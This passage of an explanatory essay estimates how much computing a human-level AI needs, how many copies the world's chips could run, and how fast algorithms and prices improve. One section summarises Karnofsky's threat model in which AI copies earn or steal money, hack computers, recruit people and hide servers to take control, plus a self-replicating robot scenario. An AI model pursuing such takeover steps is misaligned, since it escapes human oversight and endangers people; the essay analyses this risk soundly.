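Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, argues that evolution has already brought the brain close to the limits of energy efficiency. Like Dettmers, he sees moving data as the main constraint on computing. He calculates the minimum energy a signal needs per unit of distance along a wire, and he thinks the brain operates near this minimum. If so, no redesign will produce a human-level mind that runs on a tiny fraction of the brain's 20 watts, which is one reason he sees little room for an AI to improve itself. Cannell has also estimated that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics processors, mainly because of memory.

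Byrnes and other critics reply that the minimum applies only to certain kinds of wire. A nerve fibre spends energy pumping charged atoms along its whole length, but it only carries a bit from one place to another. Landauer's limit sets a minimum for erasing bits, not for carrying them. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10 to 100 billion times *kT* as heat, and Byrnes doubts that each spike does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work. The critics seem to be right that the brain is far from any fundamental limit, but Cannell could still be right that computers built from ordinary wires won't do much better.

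Existing chips may already match the brain's energy efficiency. If the brain handles 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic signals a second on 20 watts, each signal uses between 2 × 10^−13 and 2 × 10^−12 joules. An H100 at full speed uses 7 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP, which is in the same range. If a signal is equivalent to one FLOP, as Byrnes assumes, the H100 is about as energy-efficient as the brain. If it is equivalent to 1,000 FLOP, the brain is about 1,000 times more efficient.

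Neither answer would limit the number of minds much. The world's AI chips together drew about 10 gigawatts in January 2026, enough for 500 million brains at 20 watts each. Byrnes points out that even an AI using 1,000 times as much energy as a brain would cost only about $2 an hour in electricity.

### The case that chips are the obstacle

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the strongest numerical argument that hardware will hold AI back. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI whose doctoral research was on possible replacements for the silicon transistor.

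"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. The paper lists ten things that would have to happen, estimates the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. For the two that concern hardware, it gives a 16% chance that the cost of running an AI falls below $25 for each hour of human-equivalent work, and a 46% chance that industry then builds enough chips and power stations.

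To reach the 16%, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start by estimating that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. With 10^14 synapses, that is one to ten million FLOP per synapse per second, whereas Dalrymple estimates 1,000 and Byrnes at most one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that an AI might need much less computation than a brain, because engineers are free of many of evolution's constraints, or much more, because early versions of a technology are usually bad. They therefore give an 80% chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's.

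They estimate that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains. A simple calculation gives the same gap. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $25 rents ten of them for an hour, and together they perform 10^16 FLOP/s. A mind that needed 10^21 FLOP/s would cost 100,000 times as much, or $2.5 million an hour. They expect hardware to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude in fifteen years, because the silicon transistor is near its limits and has no real successor. They also doubt that AI will speed this up much, since better designs can't overcome the physical limits of semiconductors.

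Their conclusion depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Their range for what an AI might need is roughly a bell curve centred on 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. About 16% of that curve lies below 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so they must expect $25 an hour to buy roughly that much computing. Centring the same curve on Carlsmith's 10^15 puts nearly 80% of it below that point. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about transistors and still think running costs will probably fall far enough.

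Landauer's limit gives a reason to doubt their figure. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases about 1,000 bits, as it might in an ordinary chip, the brain can't perform more than 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. With a much better design that erases only 16 bits per FLOP, it could reach 4 × 10^20, but only if it wasted almost no energy. An ordinary computer might still need 10^20 or 10^21 FLOP/s to imitate a brain in fine detail, though Byrnes expects a good programmer to avoid needing that much.

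The 46% comes from a similar range of possibilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say manufacturing will be easy if AI needs about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it needs about a billion, especially when investors can't be sure of a return. The table shows how many wafers it would take to run 40 million minds, equal to about a quarter of the American workforce. It assumes 40 H100s per wafer and the 2025 output of 3.8 million advanced wafers a year, and excludes memory and packaging.

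| FLOP/s per mind | Wafers for 40 million minds | Time to make them at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 100,000 | 10 days |
| 10^15 | 1 million | 3 months |
| 10^17 | 100 million | 26 years |
| 10^20 | 100 billion | 26,000 years |

They think chips could become 100 times better, which would reduce the last row to a billion wafers and 260 years. They are right that the industry could not make that many wafers by 2043.

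### What has happened since 2023

Supply has already passed the low end of their range. AI chips used close to 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, about 10% of the world's total. If 100,000 wafers are enough, the industry now makes that many for AI every three months. A billion wafers is still as far out of reach as they said.

Their forecast that hardware would improve 100-fold in fifteen years, or about 36% a year, has also held up reasonably well. Some recent chips have done much better than that on particular jobs. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as the older H200 on Epoch AI's index of how many AI agents a chip can serve at once, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). But a GB300 costs more and has more silicon, so the gain per dollar is smaller. Epoch AI expects the next generation to improve the score by a factor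 of only about 2.2.

AI prices have fallen much faster than hardware has improved. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of better algorithms. At that rate, the price falls more in two years than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to fall in fifteen from better hardware. The figure comes from tests in mathematics, science and games that AI systems can already do, so it doesn't measure the price of work that no AI can do yet.

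AI already costs well under $25 an hour for some work. In October 2025, Epoch AI looked at programming tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It found that on a task that takes a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to a million tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. This cost $1 to $10 at the time, while a software engineer might charge $50 to $100 for the hour.

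Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Combined with the figures above, this means an hour of human work took GPT-5 between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP. That averages 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s over the hour, mostly below Byrnes's upper bound and at least half a million times lower than 10^20. Chips run language models at only a fraction of their rated speed, so the hardware's rated speed must be several times higher. Even so, programming is intellectually demanding, and GPT-5 did some of it with a tiny fraction of the computing power that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain uses. They could answer that the tasks GPT-5 fails at require the rest of that power.

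Even if both hardware steps were certain to succeed, their method would give only 5.4%, because they also expect trouble with algorithms, learning speed, robots, regulation and war. Their definition is also demanding, as it excludes an AI that is superhuman but expensive. They say they are considering dangers from AI that does ordinary work in bulk. For a single exceptional act, such as designing a weapon that could wipe out humanity, they say cost is irrelevant because someone needs to do it only once. Their hardware argument therefore gives no reassurance about an attack of that kind.

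### Dividing up the world's chips

The world's chips had a combined computing power of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s in January 2026. Dividing that by the computing power one human-level AI needs gives the number that could run at once.

| FLOP/s per mind | Basis | H100s per mind | Minds on the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 0.1 | 150 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 1 | 15 million |
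| 10^17 | Dalrymple; sparse wiring | 100 | 150,000 |
| 10^20 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 100,000 | 150 |
| 10^21 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 1 million | 15 |

Uncertainty about the brain matters far more than uncertainty about chip production. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of chips could be wrong by half without changing the overall conclusion, but the estimate of how much computing power a human-level AI needs could be wrong by a factor of a million. If each AI needed 10^14 FLOP/s, a single H100 could run ten of them, whereas an AI that needed 10^20 FLOP/s would take up a data centre drawing about 140 megawatts.

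Growth in the stock of chips can make up for a moderately high requirement. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows tenfold in about two and a half years. A requirement of 10^16 instead of 10^15 would delay any given population of AIs by that long, and 10^17 would delay it by five years. At 10^20 the delay would be more than twelve years, but the industry would probably run short of electricity first.

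The table assumes that every chip runs human-level AI, but many companies now own the chips and use them for other things. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Byrnes expects this to change quickly once someone has an AI that can do any remote job. Its owner could turn computing into income, so it could outbid nearly everyone else for rented chips and use the profits to rent more. If several companies had such an AI, they would bid against one another, but the chips would run human-level AI whoever won. A government that feared theft or loss of control might forbid the use of rented chips and keep its AI on its own machines.

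### Counts based on real models

Another way to count AI workers is to measure what existing models produce. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch's researchers first estimated how much text GPT-5 could produce. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could perform around 10^25 FLOP a day after allowing for the low speeds at which chips run language models. That is enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The researchers also estimated actual use from the number of ChatGPT messages, about 4 billion a day, and got 20 trillion tokens. They combined the two estimates into a figure of 19 trillion tokens a day.

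The estimate also depends on how many tokens make up a day's human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a day of human work on METR's programming tasks, which reduces the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. The final estimate of 7 million combines both approaches.

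As a check, Epoch AI notes that Google's models reportedly handled 35 trillion tokens a day. This is weaker support than it looks, because Google's total counts tokens processed, which normally include text the model reads as well as text it writes. Reading can make up most of the total, and an agent that rereads its notes adds tokens without doing proportionally more work. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, more than 85% of the tokens used by agents come from text that the model has already processed and stored.

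If each worker needed 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, the same chips would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says that this is around 500 times lower than its own estimate, but its figures give a ratio of about 70. Part of the difference arises because the brain-based count is for minds that work day and night, while Epoch's digital workers each do one eight-hour day. Adjusting for this reduces the gap to about twentyfold.

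A year later, Epoch AI based an estimate on high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips could be built with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then estimated how many agents those chips could run. Epoch AI reports 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion.

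If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips shipped in those three years might add up to about 100 million H100-equivalents. On the newer estimate, each H100-equivalent would then run between 0.3 and 1.7 leading-model agents. On the 2025 estimate, each would run about 15 digital workers for eight hours a day, or five round the clock. An agent in the newer estimate therefore needs roughly 3 to 15 times as much hardware as one of the earlier round-the-clock workers.

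Memory is a likely reason. An agent on a long task has to keep its history in memory. Epoch AI's index for comparing chips, for instance, assumes that each request involves about 262,000 stored tokens and only about 1,000 new ones. A chip running many agents can run out of memory for their histories while it still has spare computing capacity. The index is also theoretical. When Epoch AI checked it on the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

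*Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario for AI's near future, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its computing power. Measured by speed alone, they would match 50 million people. The forecast relies on large improvements in algorithms and on specialised chips.

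| Estimate | Chips | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | Eight hours of human work a day | 7 million |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Memory shipped worldwide, 2025–2027 | One agent running on a leading model | 33–171 million |
| AI 2027, for late 2027 | 6% of one leading company's compute | One copy at 50 times human speed | 1 million |

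Estimates for AI systems that don't exist yet differ even more, because we don't know how much compute they will need to run. One forum post estimates how many copies a company could run if it trained a human-level AI in 2030. If the compute needed to run a model rises in proportion to the compute needed to train it, the company could run between 8,000 and 90,000 copies. If each copy needs only as much compute as GPT-4 did, it could run 6 billion. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a figure based on the human brain, it could run 22 million. In the past, the compute needed to run models has risen much more slowly than the compute needed to train them, so the range of 8,000 to 90,000 is probably too low.

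### What a human-equivalent hides

Part of the disagreement is about how fast people think. Tom Davidson, who studied AI progress at Open Philanthropy, assumes about 10 words a second for everything a person thinks, says and writes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumes 100 tokens a minute. With the same chips and model, Aschenbrenner's figure gives eight times as many AI workers.

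An agent can also work all 168 hours of the week, more than four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. If 33 to 171 million agents ran nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Li and Bye say that agents on this scale could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today.

But hours worked are a poor measure of what gets done. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI's 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees, because they can't do many of the tasks in those jobs at any price. If an AI can do 90% of a job and the remaining 10% needs a person, that person limits the output however many copies are running. A single conversion rate that overcounts a model's work at programming can also undercount it at translation, where the model may need far less effort than a human translator.

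Large numbers of workers are also hard to coordinate. In a July 2026 report summarised by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers may make limited progress unless someone finds good ways to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If a million human-equivalents all work on one problem, they may achieve little more than a thousand would, though they may achieve a great deal on a million separate tasks.

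### Could AIs no cleverer than people win by numbers?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He reasoned that because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If those copies wanted to take control, they could earn or steal money, hack into computers, pay or persuade people to help them, and set up servers where governments could not reach them. They could also work without rest and share what they learned.

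If training a human-level AI takes about 10^30 FLOP and each copy runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, the compute used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. No known training run has come close to using that much compute. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 could run about 160,000 such copies for a year, or 16,000 if each needed 10^15 FLOP/s.

Byrnes questions whether training has to take so much computing. A person takes about 20 years to grow up and become an engineer, so "training" a human brain takes only about 20 times as much computing as running it for a year. If AI eventually learns as efficiently as people do, the computing used to train one would run just 20 copies for a year. That wouldn't make AI much safer, because almost anyone could then afford to train one, and the world's other chips could still run it. The stock of chips in January 2026 was enough to run 150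 million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each.

Numbers would help the AIs only if they worked together. People with similar abilities rarely unite behind a single goal, and rival companies' AIs might not either. But copies of one model have the same training, so if one of them would join a plot, many of the others probably would too. Unlike a human army, the AIs would also depend on data centres that people could switch off, and on power stations and chip factories that people run.

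Byrnes considers whether AIs could do without people. He imagines one AI on a surviving server that controls a single robot, which builds a second robot from scrap, and so on until the robots have built an industry. He thinks this is plausible if an AI runs on modest hardware. If controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end processors, the plan would fail, because the robots would have to build a data centre for every new robot.

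Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the low estimates of how much computing power a human-level AI needs. If it needs 10^15 FLOP/s or less, the world already has enough chips to run tens of millions of AI workers, and an organised group of that size could be extremely dangerous. If it needs 10^20, the world's chips could run only about 150, and each would need a data centre with 100,000 H100s, which would be very hard to hide.

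## Can better algorithms get more from the same chips?

The number of AIs that the world's chips can run depends on how much computing each one needs, and better methods keep reducing that amount. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, an early language model. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has since written nanochat, a program that can train a model for $73 to do as well as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this roughly 600-fold drop in cost, and better methods for the remaining factor of 100.

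A hundredfold gain in seven years means efficiency almost doubled every year. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.6 times to 60 times, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

### Measuring efficiency

Researchers usually pick a level of performance and track how much training compute it takes to reach it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, express the gain from a new method as

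*gain at C = C ÷ C′*

where *C* is the compute that a developer spends with the old method and *C′* is the compute with which the new method does equally well. If the new method needs 10^23 FLOP to match what the old one does with 10^24, the gain is ten. The gain may be different at another value of *C*.

The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on the choice of target. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because early programs could soon reach it just by using more compute. With a very hard target, early programs might need an absurd amount of compute, so better algorithms would seem to explain almost all of the progress.

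For language models, researchers can use many levels of performance at once by fitting a formula such as

*loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on, and *E* is the part of the loss that no model could remove. Researchers estimate the other constants from data. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Epoch AI fitted a formula of this kind to models from 2012 to 2023 and treated each year's better methods as if they made *N* and *D* larger. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year.

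### Where the gains come from

The biggest single gain came from a new network design, the transformer. Many language models of the mid-2010s were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer loses less information because each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones, and it can process a whole passage at once during training. Many newer models also use a "mixture of experts", which splits part of the network into many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each token. The model can then have more weights without doing more arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture of experts at about twofold.

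Developers have also learned to divide their compute better between model size and training data. An influential rule from 2020 favoured larger models over more data. In 2022, DeepMind's experiments with a model called Chinchilla showed that the two should grow in proportion. Other changes to the training method, such as better ways of adjusting the weights, have each brought gains of less than twofold.

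Better data may have mattered more than any of these smaller changes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. They studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 dataset came from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered with a program trained to recognise useful text. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two.

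Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The large model's answers make cleaner training material than ordinary web text, and if the training also uses the probabilities the large model assigned to each possible next word, the small model learns which wrong answers were nearly right. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT with 40% fewer weights and only 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train BERT first. Distillation from a larger model reduces the compute that an existing ability requires and does little to create new ones, though a developer can also let a model work on a problem at length and then train it to reach the answer quickly.

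Other gains come from making better use of the chip. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take up half the memory. FlashAttention, which organises a transformer's calculations so that the chip moves less data to and from memory, tripled the speed of some training runs. Byrnes points out that such gains have a ceiling, since a number can't have less than one bit and a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. A training run at 40% of the chip's rated speed can become at most 2.5 times faster without changing the number format.

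Developers can also run a finished model more efficiently. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and newer designs share or compress these so that one chip can serve more users. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one with the large model.

### Why the estimates disagree

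In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed many AI tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, with a wide margin of error. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least training compute for their level of ability. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Unlike Epoch's threefold figure, this estimate includes post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or teach it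 to reason.

Catching up is easier than leading, because a latecomer can distil the leader's model, copy its published methods and skip the approaches that failed. Some of the apparent gain may also come from training newer models on the kinds of questions used in the tests. Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. They need less training compute for a given score but generate much more text for each answer, so part of the saving in training is offset by the extra compute needed to run them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

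Even the threefold figure is uncertain. Epoch's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Ho, one of its authors, reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

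One direct comparison supports the view that algorithms become several times more efficient each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 from 2020, but it does much better on a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. Byrnes suspects that this counts some progress twice. If a company buys more chips, finds that they spend more time waiting for one another and then fixes the problem, its engineers may record an efficiency gain. But the fix only restores the earlier efficiency, and the extra chips already count as growth in compute. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

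### The falling price of an ability

Prices reflect gains in both training and running AI models. Epoch AI measured the 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices by finding the cheapest way to reach various scores on its five tests at different dates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level science exam. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, cutting the price by a factor of more than 700.

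That is an unusually large drop, since a 13-fold yearly fall would cut the price less than 50-fold in eighteen months. Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, but after two years the rate slows to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject, and is lowest for games (7- to 10-fold a year) and highest for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, compared prices per token and found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year.

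Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the 13-fold fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of 8.7 for everything else. Hardware may account for more than this, because the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. If the improvement in performance per dollar exceeded the 1.49-fold figure by the same ratio, hardware accounts for a factor of about 2.6 and everything else for a factor of 5.

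Some of that remainder comes from business decisions. Competition reduces profit margins, and AI companies may sell below cost to win customers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. To try to remove the business effects, they looked only at open models, which competing companies can offer, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about threefold a year. Byrnes accepts this figure for running costs and thinks distillation explains most of it. As the largest models improve, developers can distil them into better small models, which then reach levels that used to require a large one.

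### How soon an ability becomes widespread

A company that sells access to a cheap model can still refuse dangerous requests or cut off a customer. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a useful measure of how quickly an ability spreads beyond its first developer.

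In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind the leading models. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Epoch also found in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the leading models of less than a year earlier. If this continues, millions of people will have access to an ability about a year after it first appears in a large data centre.

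The real lag is probably longer than the tests suggest. Developers who are behind have a strong reason to train for well-known tests, and a distilled model may copy a leading model's answers to common questions without being as good at unusual ones. The lag could also grow if companies stopped publishing their best weights. But once a dangerous model is public, withholding later ones can't undo the release. A shortage of chips would then protect people only if it left attackers with too few to run the model.

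### Four years without new chips

Suppose that factories stopped making AI chips and researchers kept tripling efficiency every year. After four years, effective compute would be

*3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81*

times greater. This is about twice what four years of growth in chips at the recent rate would provide, since 2.5 multiplied by itself four times is 39. A developer who began a hundredfold short of a danger threshold would reach it in a little over four years without a single new chip.

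The result depends heavily on which estimate of progress is right.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Gain after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 19 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Formula fitted to past models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 81 |
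| Ho and colleagues | Many tests on one scale | 6 | 1,300 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 66,000–13 million |

MIRI's range measures how quickly other developers can reach a level of capability once one developer has reached it. Part of that speed comes from copying a leader who used far more compute, so we can't use the range to estimate how far the most capable models would advance on a fixed stock of chips.

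### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even 81 may be too high, because past gains in efficiency partly depended on growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million weights. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,400-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

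Suppose developers use the same transformer design every year and increase training compute about fourfold a year, as they have in the past. Their models will seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, even though nobody has invented anything, but their efficiency won't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Gains like those over the LSTM would stop if compute stopped growing.

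Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only 20-fold between 2012 and 2023 at a small, fixed scale of 10^16 FLOP, or about 30% a year. Four years at that rate would multiply effective compute by less than three. Their estimate leaves out improvements in data. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold a year includes them and also holds compute fixed, so it is a better guide to what would happen if chips stayed the same. Even that is probably too low for leading developers, because it covers only published methods and filtered web text and excludes post-training and AI-written data.

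There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers from Gundlach and colleagues. They extended their trends across about five orders of magnitude in compute, and researchers have spent much less effort learning to train large LSTMs than large transformers. Ho also points out that AI has improved in the last year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily.

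A freeze would also leave developers with today's very large stock of chips, so a new algorithm that worked best at large scale could show its full advantage immediately. Individual training runs could keep growing for a while too, because the largest known run used only about a thousandth of what the world's chips can do in a year. A gain of 6- to 81-fold seems a reasonable guess for four years without new chips, and a discovery as important as the transformer could push it higher.

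### The compute needed to find better algorithms

Researchers also need chips to test new ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used in their published experiments on each.

Many important ideas took very little computing power to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do in little more than a day. A quarter of the 36 innovations Barnett examined needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and didn't require training a whole model. Barnett finds that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 if they had been limited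 to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2.

These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing that showed an idea still helped in large models. That testing can take a lot of computing power. For example, Chinchilla corrected a mistake that made little difference in small models, and finding it took many large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so a researcher with eight H100s might discard a breakthrough. This would limit AI researchers too.

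Barnett finds that the compute used for experiments has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that growth continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. That would be too much for most universities, but 1,000 H100s is less than a ten-thousandth of the world's AI chips in January 2026. If the stock of chips were frozen, there would still be plenty for individual experiments, though large companies would have to choose between running more of them, training bigger models and serving customers.

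### How much improvement is left

Nobody knows the minimum compute an AI would need to learn a particular job. Progress on traditional algorithms has slowed. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) finds that researchers improved 34% of the known families of these algorithms in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms may already have been as good as mathematics allows, or researchers may have found the easy improvements first.

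Some sources of AI progress will run out in the same way. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can filter a fixed collection only so many times. Developers may make further progress by using AI to write new training material, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

The brain suggests that learning methods could still improve a lot. By Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, a person uses about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in the first twenty years of life. Training Grok 4 took about 800 times as much. This comparison leaves out evolution's contribution, but if engineers could match the brain's efficiency at learning, a company with 1,000 H100s could train a human-level AI in about three weeks, even at 40% of the chips' rated speed.

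## How much more can an AI do when it has more computing power?

More chips and better algorithms both raise effective compute, but AI becomes more dangerous only if the extra compute adds useful ability. Each additional unit of compute adds less ability than the one before. These diminishing returns put a ceiling on the danger only if ability levels off before it becomes dangerous.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

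Researchers call the relation between a model's errors and the resources spent on training it a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

*L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)*

Here *L* is the loss, *L∞* is the part that can't be removed, *C* is the training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants. DeepMind's Chinchilla results imply an *α* of about 0.15, so halving the removable part of the loss takes

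*2^(1/0.15) ≈ 100*

times as much compute. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase, or 10,000 times the original amount.

So far, compute has grown fast enough to meet these requirements. A training run with a thousand times the compute of the largest so far would cut the removable loss by about 65%, if the law still held at that scale. Such a run would take all the chips the world had in January 2026 about a year.

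A scaling law is a curve fitted to past results, so it might not hold in the future. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating it as a universal theorem. The law also assumes that developers have enough fresh data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that each further pass over the same data helps less.

Loss is also only an indirect measure of what a model can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same mix of data and with the same loss have similar abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varies widely from task to task. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on standard tests rises predictably with training compute, whereas *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points to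 tasks on which performance falls as models get larger, sometimes before it improves. A developer can therefore forecast the next model's loss fairly well without knowing which dangerous skills it will have.

### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in task length

A small improvement in accuracy can matter a great deal when a job has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

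*H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)*

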